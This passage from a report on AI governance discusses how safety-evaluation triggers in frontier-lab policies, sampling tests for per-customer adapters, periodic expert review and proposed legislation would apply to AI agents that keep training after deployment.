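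Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), since revised, had the evaluation trigger best suited to continual training. The company aimed to evaluate its models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The second condition doesn't depend on what counts as a new model, so a model that kept training would still be due for evaluation four times a year.

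None of these policies was designed for deployments where each customer has a separate model. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together and to justify the grouping. That would be reasonable for adapters on one base model if someone tested a random sample. But even if 300 adapters chosen randomly from 10,000 all passed, as many as 100 of the 10,000 could still be faulty, so the adapters trained on the most unusual data should be tested separately.

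For medical software, Feng and colleagues suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving updates in between. This arrangement would also suit deployed agents, with more frequent full reviews. The automatic policy could compare each update with both the last approved checkpoint and the last one that experts fully reviewed. Each full review would then set a new reference and start a new error budget.

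*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes stricter principles for legislation on frontier AI. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and that regulators could block both. For an agent that never stops training, the effect would depend on how the law defined "new". The agent could hardly update at all if every checkpoint counted, but it could change for years after a single assessment if only a fresh training run did. Mathur also reports that Anthropic now assesses significant advances in its training methods for safety before it adopts them. A law could similarly require a new assessment of a deployed agent whenever its developer changes the update rule.
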